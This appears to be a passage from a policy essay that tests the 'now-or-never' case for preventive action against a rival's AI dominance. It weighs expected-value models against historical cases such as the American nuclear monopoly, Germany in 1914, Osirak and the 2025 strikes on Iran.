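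For a follower, however, that change would matter. At a discount factor of 0.97, it would raise the reward of averting the dominance from 5.8 to 8.3. If the erosion rate started at 1 in 220, removing three-quarters of it would raise the reward only from 8.4 to 9.3. The claim that AI would change the causes of decline therefore adds more to the case for acting early if hegemonies have normally been short.

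The opposite claim, that every dominance ends eventually, matters little to the follower unless the end comes soon. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, and Poland regained its independence in 1918, after war and revolution had brought down all three empires. The Poles outlasted their conquerors by keeping their language, their church and the memory of a state. At an annual discount factor of 0.97, independence regained after 123 years is worth about 2% as much as independence today.

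## Whether the present is really the last chance to act

Most governments would rather prevent a conquest than wait 123 years for independence, but they would still have to decide when to act against a rival. The fifth premise of the now-or-never argument, that the state will have no later chance, needs evidence separate from the evidence that the rival's dominance would be permanent.

### Three claims about delay

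A minister who says "now or never" may mean that acting later would cost more, be less likely to work, or be impossible. Only the last of these justifies the word "never". The other two are reasons to hurry, but a government can weigh them against the reasons to wait.

In March 1936, German troops entered the Rhineland, which the peace treaties had demilitarised. France and Britain could probably have driven them out with a small fraction of the losses later suffered in the Second World War. Because they waited, France spent four years under occupation. But Britain, its allies and the French forces that fought on still defeated Germany. A French minister who said "now or never" in 1936 would therefore have been wrong, even though waiting led to far greater losses.

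The permanence of an outcome doesn't determine when the opportunity to prevent it closes. Suppose a rival's dominance will begin in ten years and never end. The opportunity might close in the second year if the rival moves its data centres underground, or in the ninth if it doesn't. It might stay open after the tenth year if the rival still depends on a machine that only the other side makes. The dominance would be equally permanent in each case if nobody acted, but the deadline depends on how the rival protects itself and on what the other side can still do.

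Evidence that early action works better than late action also doesn't show that the present is the last chance to act. In Sytsma's simulations, early restrictions on the leader's chips worked better than late ones, but both usually failed when AI progress reinforced itself.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose that a rival's permanent dominance would cost a state 100, that an attack would cost it 30, and that an attack today has an 80% chance of preventing the dominance. If nobody attacks, the dominance has a 50% chance of coming about. Compared with doing nothing, acting now is worth

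0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 10

Half the time, the state would be paying 30 to prevent something that was never going to happen. If it waits until it knows the truth, it pays only when the danger is real. Suppose the delay cuts the chance of success to 60%. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × (0.6 × 100 − 30) = 15

Waiting is the better choice here, even though a later attack is less likely to work. But if the delay cut the chance of success to 20%, a later attack would gain the state 20 on average and lose it 30. The state would then not attack even after learning that the worst case was true, so waiting would be worth nothing.

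| Chance of permanent dominance | Chance that a later attack works | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 15 |
| 50% | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 60% | 42 | 27 |
| 10% | No later chance | −22 | 0 |

With an even chance of dominance, acting now is better only if delay would cut the chance of success below 50%. If delay instead raised the cost and left the chance of success at 80%, acting now would be better only if the cost more than doubled, to above 60. A state that is already 90% sure that dominance will occur has little to learn by waiting, so even a moderate fall in the chance of success is a good reason to act now.

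A state can have good reason not to act even when it will never get another chance. The bottom row is a true last chance, but the state should still let it pass, because acting now is worth −22 at a 10% chance of dominance. With these figures, a last chance is worth taking only if the chance of dominance is above 37.5%.

Waiting is worth 15 only if the state learns the truth for certain and in time. If its intelligence service gave the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 9, slightly less than acting now. Waiting would also lose its advantage if there were more than a one-in-three chance that the opportunity would close before the state noticed. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how well a government can judge what its rival is doing.

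### Whether a government would notice the chance closing

RAND has used exercises to explore how officials might make this judgment. Predd and colleagues ran one scenario six times. In the first part, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for direct government support. The participants had to decide what the president should do.

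Both reports are poor evidence of a deadline. A plan to achieve AGI in 12 months may fail, and a company that wants government money has a reason to exaggerate. The participants recognised that they had to judge whether the technical claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable first-mover advantage, which suggests they didn't think the government could do this yet.

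Participants' estimates of how much time they had depended on what they meant by AGI. Two officials working from the same intelligence could set different deadlines if one meant the first system that matches people at most tasks and the other meant the first that can automate research. Participants' recommendations also depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American progress or hindering China's, while those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

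An exercise can't show how accurate such judgments would be, because a fictional scenario has no real date after which action would be too late. Girven describes the purpose of RAND's series of exercises as preparedness rather than prediction. Only real cases in which governments thought they had a last chance can show how well they recognise one.

### The case for exploiting the American nuclear monopoly

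From 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. American officials expected the Soviet Union to build its own eventually, and some Americans wanted to prevent this by war or the threat of war. Unlike a follower in AI, the United States was ahead and feared losing its advantage. But like a follower, these Americans did not know when their chance to act would end.

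Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces much of the argument to theories of air power. No defence could stop every bomber, so destroying the enemy's bombers before they took off seemed safest. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, was the main author of a report on the air campaign against Japan. It argued that an enemy commits an overt act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. By this definition, attacking a country that was merely arming would count as self-defence. In a secret 1948 memorandum, Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war with nuclear weapons.

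A similar proposal reached President Truman. In 1946 the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, and a board under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, evaluated the results. In December 1947 the board recommended that the country revise its idea of aggression and prepare to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, put brackets around these paragraphs so that Truman would consider them carefully. They noted that the decision was political and did not argue against the change.

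Some of this was closer to preemption than to prevention. Gentile uses "preventive war" for striking an enemy that appears to threaten an air attack, which could include an enemy whose bombers are about to take off. The Compton board's wording fits either case, while Anderson's covers an enemy years from being ready. This makes it hard to count how many officials wanted to exploit the monopoly and how many only wanted permission to strike first in a crisis.

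Outside the government, the best-known advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, though scholars still dispute what he advocated. Perkins writes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war in the early postwar years. Critics have accused him of wanting to force the Soviet Union into a world government by war and of later denying that he had. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent a war rather than start one, and that his inaccurate later statements made him look as if he had something to hide.

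The two readings differ less than they seem to, because someone who makes a conditional threat has to decide what to do if the other side refuses. In the example above, suppose the rival has an even chance of accepting an ultimatum, and losing surprise cuts the chance of military success to 60%. The ultimatum is worth 25, compared with 10 for a surprise attack. All of that value comes from cases where the rival gives in and keeps its word. After a refusal, war would bring an average gain of 30 and losses of 30, so the rival would have good reason to doubt the threat.

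The evidence about John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the bomb, is weaker. Writers often quote him as saying that if someone proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today. A 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine made the remark famous. He may well have said something like it, but a remark reported after his death doesn't show what he would have advised a president to do.

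Historians also disagree about how common such views were. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Gentile quotes, wrote that preventive war was a live issue only among a "very small but earnest minority". The historian Marc Trachtenberg holds that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had realised, as Jervis reports in a roundtable on Trachtenberg's book (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012). Trachtenberg had once thought otherwise but changed his mind after archival research. Betts accepts much of this evidence but complains that Trachtenberg gives too little weight to the difference between preemptive and preventive war. That difference also affects who counts as an advocate, so Brodie and Trachtenberg may be partly describing different groups.

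### What the bombs could have done

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The stockpile held only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. The bombs were stored unassembled, and a team of about 39 people needed two days to put one together.

In 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied the probable effects of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. A year earlier, the United States had fewer than 70 atomic bombs. According to Gentile, the Harmon Report concluded that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will to fight, and might even strengthen it.

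*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, raised similar doubts. Even if the bombers destroyed every target, the Soviet Union might not ask for terms, and its army could still occupy Western Europe. A preventive war could therefore have brought about much of the domination it was supposed to prevent.

The American stockpile grew from nine bombs in mid-1946 to about 300 in 1950, so in one respect the United States was in a far better position to attack after its monopoly had ended. Trachtenberg's earlier article *A "Wasting Asset"*, which follows American strategy from 1949 to 1954, describes officials who felt weak in 1950 and became more confident once the subsequent military build-up had produced results. A state that is growing stronger may still have its best opportunity ahead of it, even if its rival is growing stronger too.

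### How far out the estimates were

A government that planned to use its last chance would have needed to know when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how the official estimates changed:

| Date of the estimate | When the Soviet Union might have a bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
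| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The most probable date was nearly four years too late, and even the earliest possible date, mid-1950, was about ten months too late. The July 1948 memorandum to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, had called that earliest date only "remotely possible". Steury remarks that the estimates became more precise but less accurate as analysts did more work. An American government that had prepared to attack in 1952, a year before the most probable date, would have been about three years late.

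The analysts' main mistake was about uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good ore, and they assumed that its programme would take about as long as the American one. They trusted the surveys over better evidence they already had. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium.

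The estimate wasn't corrected immediately even after the test. Burr (2009) reports that an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters on 3 September. Scientists spent the next weeks confirming that it came from a bomb. On 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, CIA analysts who had lost touch with the scientific work issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Truman announced the test three days later.

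The test ended the monopoly, but it may not have ended the chance to act. Burr notes that by the end of 1951 the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs it could deliver, and that it didn't produce them in quantity until 1953. American officials soon adopted a later deadline. NSC 68 projected a Soviet stockpile of 200 bombs by 1954 and treated a stockpile of that size as the critical point. Its dates deserve some caution, because the document was meant to win support for more military spending. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of the government, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* recounts.

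### Why Truman's government refused

The National Security Council paper said that some Americans wanted war "in the near future", and set out their reasons before rejecting them. They argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back only because it was not yet ready. Some added that democracies would never mobilise their full strength without a war. The paper called this a powerful argument in the light of history, but said the free world had to prove it wrong.

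The objections were partly military and partly moral. A surprise attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and the long war that followed would devastate Western Europe. Many Americans, and even more people in other countries, would find the attack repugnant and doubt that the war was just. This would make it hard to build a stable international order afterwards, so military victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the contest of ideas. The paper made an exception for preemption, meaning an attack in response to an enemy blow that was "on its way or about to be delivered". It also said that the United States was not prepared to threaten atomic attack to extract an agreement, which ruled out an ultimatum.

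Truman was blunter in his memoirs: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." His government also punished officials who disagreed in public. In August 1950, a year after the monopoly had ended, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. When Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, the head of the air force removed him from his post.

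It is hard to tell which objection mattered most. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that it was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars, and adds that the diplomat George Kennan considered Stalin much less reckless than Hitler. But an attack was also likely to fail while the monopoly lasted, so the moral objection was not really tested then. Later events are a better test. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs and the Soviet Union still had few ways of hitting American cities, yet the United States did not attack. This suggests that the moral and political objections mattered, although the risk of Soviet retaliation against Western Europe may also have discouraged an attack.

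NSC 68 nevertheless argued that time was short and that every delay in rearming would increase the risk of war. It called for a rapid build-up of military and economic strength, so that the dangerous date would be, "so to speak, pushed into the future". Even after one opportunity to attack had passed, the United States could still act to make the Soviet bomb less dangerous.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, a build-up costs 5 and cuts the chance of permanent dominance from 50% to 30%. This is worth 15 by itself. If the state can still learn the truth later and then attack with a 60% chance of success, that option adds 9, for a total of 24, compared with 10 for attacking now. A state that considers only attack and surrender may therefore think it faces its last chance when it has a better alternative.

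### What happened after the supposed last chance

People who had warned that a Soviet bomb would make the world more dangerous were right about that. Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's June 1950 invasion of the South. The two superpowers then built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and came close to war over Cuba in 1962.

Advocates of preventive war were wrong that the United States had to fight before the Soviet Union got the bomb or live under its domination. Nuclear deterrence held, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. NSC 68 had argued that an isolated America could not safely rely on the Soviet empire destroying itself from within. The outcome was closer to NSC 68's own plan, in which the United States would stay strong and give the Soviet system time to change, though the change took four decades.

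The United States may have avoided a nuclear war by luck, so the good result doesn't prove that waiting was a good bet. But attacking in 1948 would have meant choosing a certain, terrible war to avoid the risk of a worse one. No one would then have learned that the worse war could be avoided, and the attack's supporters would probably have claimed ever since that it had saved the country.

Officials kept identifying new last chances to act against the Soviet Union. Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent* describes a committee under the retired general James Doolittle that proposed confronting the Soviet Union in 1953, four years after its first nuclear test. President Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war soon afterwards. By then, the supposed deadline had moved from the first Soviet bomb to a large Soviet arsenal. Someone who had attacked at any of these moments would have thought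 it was the last chance.

### Germany and the growth of Russia

The German government, by contrast, went to war in 1914. Its fear of Russian power, which Fearon uses as an example of a commitment problem, was tied to a fairly definite date. Russia had adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry Russian troops west more quickly. Faster Russian mobilisation would ruin Germany's war plan, which relied on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise.

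In December 1912 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled Moltke saying in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish its arms buildup in two or three years, and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany still had a reasonable chance of winning. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also thought the future belonged to Russia, according to the diary of his adviser Kurt Riezler, though historians dispute when Riezler wrote the surviving version of some entries.

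Historians disagree about how much this fear explains. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders used the crisis of July 1914 to pursue their aim of making Germany a world power. On this view, talk of a closing opportunity partly served to justify expansion. The political scientist Dale Copeland puts much more weight on decline, arguing that German leaders chose a major war because they expected Russia to overtake them. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers*, spreads responsibility among several governments, each of which took risks without understanding where they would lead. Fear and ambition could also have worked together, since a leader who hopes to gain from a war will more readily believe it must come soon.

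Moltke argued that Germany's odds were getting worse, but he did not show that it would be unable to protect itself later. Germany could have adopted a more defensive plan, spent more on its army or tried to separate Britain from Russia. German generals had also believed an opportunity was closing in 1887, when several of them, including Moltke's uncle, urged a preventive war against Russia. Chancellor Bismarck refused, and Germany then stayed at peace with Russia for 27 years and grew much richer.

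The war did break Russia for a time. Revolution overthrew the Tsar in 1917, and in March 1918 Germany forced Russia's new rulers to give up Poland, the Baltic provinces and Ukraine. But Germany had also brought Britain and eventually the United States into the war, and it surrendered eight months later, after about two million of its soldiers had died. Nobody can know whether Russia would have become as strong as Moltke feared if Germany had waited. The revolution might have come anyway, or a richer Russia might have dominated Eastern Europe.

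### When the last chance is real

Two cases are too few to show how often such beliefs are wrong. The best-documented cases probably also make real last chances look rarer than they are, because a state that missed one may have left very few records compared with the large archives of great powers that let a supposed last chance pass and survived.

The Aztec ruler Moctezuma may have missed his last chance to act in 1519. The Spanish commander Hernán Cortés had landed with about 500 soldiers, and Moctezuma let them into his capital as guests. The Aztecs drove them out the next year and killed hundreds, but Cortés came back with tens of thousands of local allies after smallpox had ravaged the city. An attack in the first weeks might have stopped this expedition, though Spain would probably have sent others. Moctezuma had no way of knowing about smallpox or how many more Spaniards could come,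 so he was least able to recognise the danger in those first weeks, when the expedition was easiest to stop.

### How an AI deadline might differ

An AI lead could grow much faster than the Soviet arsenal did. The Soviet Union took about two years after its first test to build a handful of usable bombs, which gave the United States time to reconsider its policy. An intelligence explosion might leave only weeks or months between the first clear evidence and when action became useless. In the waiting example, this would be like the chance of later success falling from 60% to 20% before the government finished debating, which would reduce the value of waiting from 15 to zero.

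A powerful AI might also be harder to detect than a nuclear test. An atmospheric test spreads radioactive dust that a plane can collect thousands of miles away, and even then the American detection system raised 111 alarms over earthquakes and other natural events before it detected a real test. A company that trains a powerful AI and keeps it for internal use releases nothing comparable. Its rivals could still observe chip purchases, construction and electricity use, much as American intelligence observed the calcium shipments. But analysts may dismiss such evidence if it conflicts with what they already believe, as they did with the shipments in 1947.

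Poor detection makes waiting less valuable, because a government might learn the truth too late, but it also makes acting now more dangerous, because the government is more likely to attack a rival that was never going to become dominant. In the example, if the rival's chance of becoming dominant is below 37.5%, attacking is worse than doing nothing, however bad the government expects its intelligence to be later.

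The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is probably that AI could speed up its own development. Nuclear weapons could not do the research for their successors, and a country that built its first bomb four years after its rival could still deter that rival once it had a modest arsenal. The United States could therefore miss its supposed last chance to act without losing its independence. If AI speeds up AI research, the same delay might leave a follower so far behind that reaching the leader's earlier level would not protect it. But a follower could survive missing its chance to act if its nuclear weapons still deterred the leader.

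A government that wanted to wait safely could prepare for these differences. It could decide which developments would show that a rival's AI progress had become self-reinforcing, and arrange to detect them quickly. It could also protect its nuclear forces and its access to chips, so that a late warning would do less harm. These measures don't require the government to know when the chance to act will end. American analysts misjudged that date by years even for a weapon their own country had already built.

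## Whether preventive action would remove the danger

Even if a government correctly identified its last chance to act, its action would still have to work. The sixth premise of the now-or-never argument is that it would, and that the state would rather accept the consequences of acting than live under its rival's dominance. But most preventive action would only delay the rival, which could, for example, rebuild a data centre that burned down, so the danger of permanent dominance could return.

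### What a delay is worth

Suppose that a rival's permanent dominance would begin next year, and that an attack would postpone it by D years. Without the attack, the follower's loss is worth dδ/(1 − δ) today. With the attack, the follower suffers the same endless loss D years later, which multiplies its present value by δ^D. The attack is worth the difference:

dδ/(1 − δ) − δ^D · dδ/(1 − δ) = d·δ(1 − δ^D)/(1 − δ)

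The right-hand side is also the formula for the reward of averting a dominance that lasts D years, so delaying permanent dominance by five years is worth exactly as much as averting a dominance that lasts five years. With a yearly loss of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.97, the delay is worth 1.4 years of contested benefits. Averting permanent dominance altogether would be worth 9.7, so a government that used this figure to justify the attack would overstate the attack's value sevenfold.

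A delay of D years removes a share 1 − δ^D of the loss, and this share falls as patience (δ) rises. A five-year delay removes 41% of the loss at δ = 0.90, 14% at 0.97 and only 5% at 0.99. Delay therefore removes the smallest share of the loss for the governments that care most about permanence.

An attacker could plan to strike again whenever the rival recovered. If each attack costs C and gains D years, the whole series has a present cost of C/(1 − δ^D) and removes the entire loss. This is worthwhile only if C is less than d·δ(1 − δ^D)/(1 − δ), which is also the condition for a single attack to be worthwhile. A five-year delay at a cost of 2 fails this test, and repeating the attack doesn't change that. Later attacks would probably be even less worthwhile, because the rival would learn from the first to hide, bury and defend what it rebuilt.

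To earn more than this, the attacker has to use the time gained to bring about something lasting. It might catch up with the rival, for instance, or reach an agreement that holds. The table gives the value of a delay when there is some chance of such a remedy:

| Length of delay | No lasting remedy | 25% chance of one | 50% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.6 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 5 years | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
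| 10 years | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 20 years | 4.4 | 5.7 | 7.1 |

If a lasting remedy were impossible without an attack, an attack that brought a two-year delay and a 50% chance of a remedy would be worth more than one that brought a twenty-year delay and no chance. But suppose the two states would have a 40% chance of a lasting settlement if they stayed at peace. The follower would gain nothing from an attack that delayed the danger by five years but cut that chance to 30%, even if it suffered no losses.

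A delay can have a larger effect in an AI race than these figures show, because it can also change who is ahead. If the follower is one year behind and sabotage sets the leader back three years, the follower ends up two years ahead. But the former leader would then have its own now-or-never case for preventive action, and would have just learned that its rival was willing to attack.

### Iraq after Osirak

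On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it started operating. French technicians and international inspectors would have monitored the French-supplied reactor, so Iraq would have found it hard to make plutonium there unnoticed. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, nevertheless thought Iraq would eventually use it to build a bomb.

Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it continued its nuclear work. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues from Iraqi sources that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, while forcing it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. In her account, Iraq was nevertheless on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons a decade later. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who worked on the programme, said that its staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid and its budget from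 $400 million to $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists have accused Hamza of exaggerating, so the exact figures deserve little trust, though they also suggest that Iraq expanded its efforts after the raid.

The raid also made the next attack harder to plan, because the new programme enriched uranium in buildings that foreign intelligence services mostly failed to identify. When the United States and its allies bombed Iraq in 1991, their planners knew of only a few of the nuclear sites that inspectors later found.

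Supporters of the raid can point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary at the time, later thanked the commander of Israel's air force for making the 1991 war easier. The argument is serious because a nuclear-armed Iraq might have kept Kuwait. But even without the raid, Iraq might not have had a bomb by 1990, because outsiders would have watched the reactor closely.

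Iraq's defeat and the inspections that followed ended the programme. The inspections happened because Saddam Hussein had invaded a neighbour, which Israeli planners could not have counted on in 1981. The time gained did lead to a lasting solution in this case, but largely by luck.

Some strikes have had longer-lasting effects. Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007, and Syria apparently never replaced it. Syria had relied on North Korean help, had few nuclear scientists of its own, and was in a civil war less than four years later. China and the United States resemble Iraq more than Syria because they have large AI industries and could start again without foreign help. Both could rebuild far more quickly than Iraq did.

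### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists. Nine days later, American bombers struck the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and two other sites. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, but the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated in a leaked preliminary assessment that they had delayed it by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said Iran could start enriching uranium again within months.

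These estimates measure different things. Restarting a few centrifuges takes less time than restoring a whole programme, so Grossi and the Pentagon could both have been right. But nobody outside Iran could check either figure properly. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA could not verify what had happened to it, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The strikes had destroyed equipment, but they also left the attackers knowing much less about what remained.

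The strikes also strengthened the argument for an Iranian bomb, since two nuclear powers had attacked Iran while it had no nuclear weapons. It is hard to know how far Iran's leaders accepted that argument. The United States began another campaign of strikes in February 2026, eight months after the first. It probably had other aims too, but it shows how soon a government may feel the need to attack again.

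Sabotage without bombs produced a similar result. Around 2009, the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely thought to have created, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within about a year.

Diplomacy had gained more time, though that delay wasn't permanent either. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium. It would then have needed about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors could also see what it was doing. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. A follower comparing an attack with an agreement should therefore allow for the chance that either will fail.

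### What survives the bombing of a data centre

Data centres are easier to hit than Fordow, which lies under a mountain. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. These strikes show that a large building full of chips is hard to protect, even from fairly cheap weapons. But the attackers were already at war with their targets or their targets' allies, so the strikes don't show that a government would bomb a nuclear rival in peacetime.

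Much of an AI programme could survive the destruction of its data centre. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and copying them is enough to copy the model. At two bytes per number, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The code and most of the training data can be copied too. The engineers also know which methods worked and which failed, so they would not have to repeat the research.

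A bombing campaign could therefore destroy much of a rival's computing power but leave it able to use the rest. Suppose the campaign destroyed 90% of the rival's chips and the rival could not replace any. If methods kept improving at their recent rate, the rival would recover its former capability in about two years. At a discount factor of 0.97, this delay is worth roughly half a year of contested benefits. Having so few chips left for experiments might slow research and lengthen the delay, but the rival would surely replace some chips, which would shorten it.

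The factories that make advanced chips are harder to replace than data centres, and a large share of the world's supply comes from Taiwan. Destroying the factories there might set a rival back by years. But unless the attacker had another source of chips, it would lose its supply too, and the gap between the two sides could stay about the same.

Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let states and companies develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, attacks on data centres will become less effective every year. This gives a follower a reason to attack soon, but no attack on hardware could permanently prevent a rival from developing superintelligence.

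Other developers would continue too. A survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries in 2020, most of them presumably far behind the leaders. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that even before the digital era new weapons spread rapidly to other countries that could build them, and that AI will spread faster because digital technology is easier to copy. A state that destroyed the leading programme might later face a new leading programme whose developers had learned from the attack to keep their work secret.

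The target might also respond by treating AI as a national emergency. Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States, but expects the government to become more involved if China starts sabotaging those companies. This would resemble what happened in Iraq, where an attack on a reactor under international inspection led to a larger, secret weapons programme.

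### How likely a preventive attack is

These difficulties help explain why some researchers think a preventive war over AI is unlikely. Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse three scenarios in which pressure for prevention might lead to war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the first version of RAND's study. They conclude that war is improbable, and that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

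Several things could explain the difference. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, whereas a follower has to guess. It may also have better cyberweapons and intelligence, which would make an attack more effective and less damaging to itself. And because rivals that have seen one country gain AGI have a strong reason to hurry, the holder may expect its monopoly to end soon. The difference gives followers reason to worry that the leader might use its advantage to attack their programmes, but it is also a reason to doubt that followers themselves will start a war.

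The low estimate is for war, and it doesn't rule out attacks that the victim doesn't answer with force, such as a worm that corrupts a training run. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to "preventive attacks" in general when it compares preserving a monopoly with preventing one. A government could easily consider sabotage without intending a war, but its rival might treat the sabotage as an act of war.

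Slow adoption would lower the danger. Clark, summarising the study, explains that a follower that sees AI spreading gradually through the economy and the armed forces may feel it still has time to catch up. Burdette and Demelash also recommend spreading AI development across many protected data centres with spare capacity, so that destroying a few would achieve little.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. But they worry that a government might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, since the United States was prepared to risk it in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were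 visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, even if neither side had planned to attack the other's data centres.

The Cuban missile crisis is a useful comparison, but it ended through negotiation. The United States blockaded the island rather than bomb the missile sites, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. President Kennedy had considered an air strike, but his military advisers warned that it might miss some of the missiles. American leaders also didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons. A leader today might accept a similar risk, but would find it harder to negotiate away knowledge than missiles.

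### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call mutual assured AI malfunction, relies on the threat of preventive action to deter states from seeking AI dominance. They argue that a state that seeks dominance endangers its rivals, because it might either rule them or lose control of a system that harms everyone. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop it, by methods that range from secretly degrading a training run to physically destroying the equipment. If every state expects its rivals to respond this way, none should make the attempt.

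A successful threat would restrain the rival for as long as the threat remained credible, without any bombing, so this proposal does not have to rely on a temporary delay. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also combine it with measures to keep dangerous AI from spreading and to make the United States more competitive.

A threat to cause a short delay may not deter much. Suppose permanent dominance would bring the leader the 0.3 a year that the follower would lose. At a discount factor of 0.97, sabotage that set the leader back by one year would reduce the value of dominance by about 3%. The leader would probably accept that risk. To deter it, the follower would need a credible threat to sabotage every new attempt, even as the leader's AI became better at finding intruders.

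Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, assess the proposal for deterrence by sabotage as an analogue of mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires a state to strike before the danger appears and to decide when ordinary research has become a bid for dominance. Two states that both want to avoid a fight could still disagree about whether a particular training run was such a bid.

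Mazarr calls the proposal compelling and says it started a necessary debate, but he objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. His alternative of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience suits the gradual progress he expects. If AI research suddenly accelerated instead, pledges of restraint might fail when states most needed them, and much would depend on how resilient those states had become.

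### Preparing to intervene

In the CNAS report, former White House official Jacob Stokes considers what the United States should do if China came close to AGI first. He divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it alone, and both have it. The phases could blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives, which would make it hard to know when to intervene.

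The summary of the CNAS report makes nine recommendations, none of which is to bomb anything, although press accounts gave the impression that Stokes was calling for war. The recommendation closest to military action is an exercise to test "when and how" the United States might intervene to stop China. Others include diplomatic channels with China and a better system for tracking progress towards AGI. Stokes did describe what a state could do. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as observing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack.

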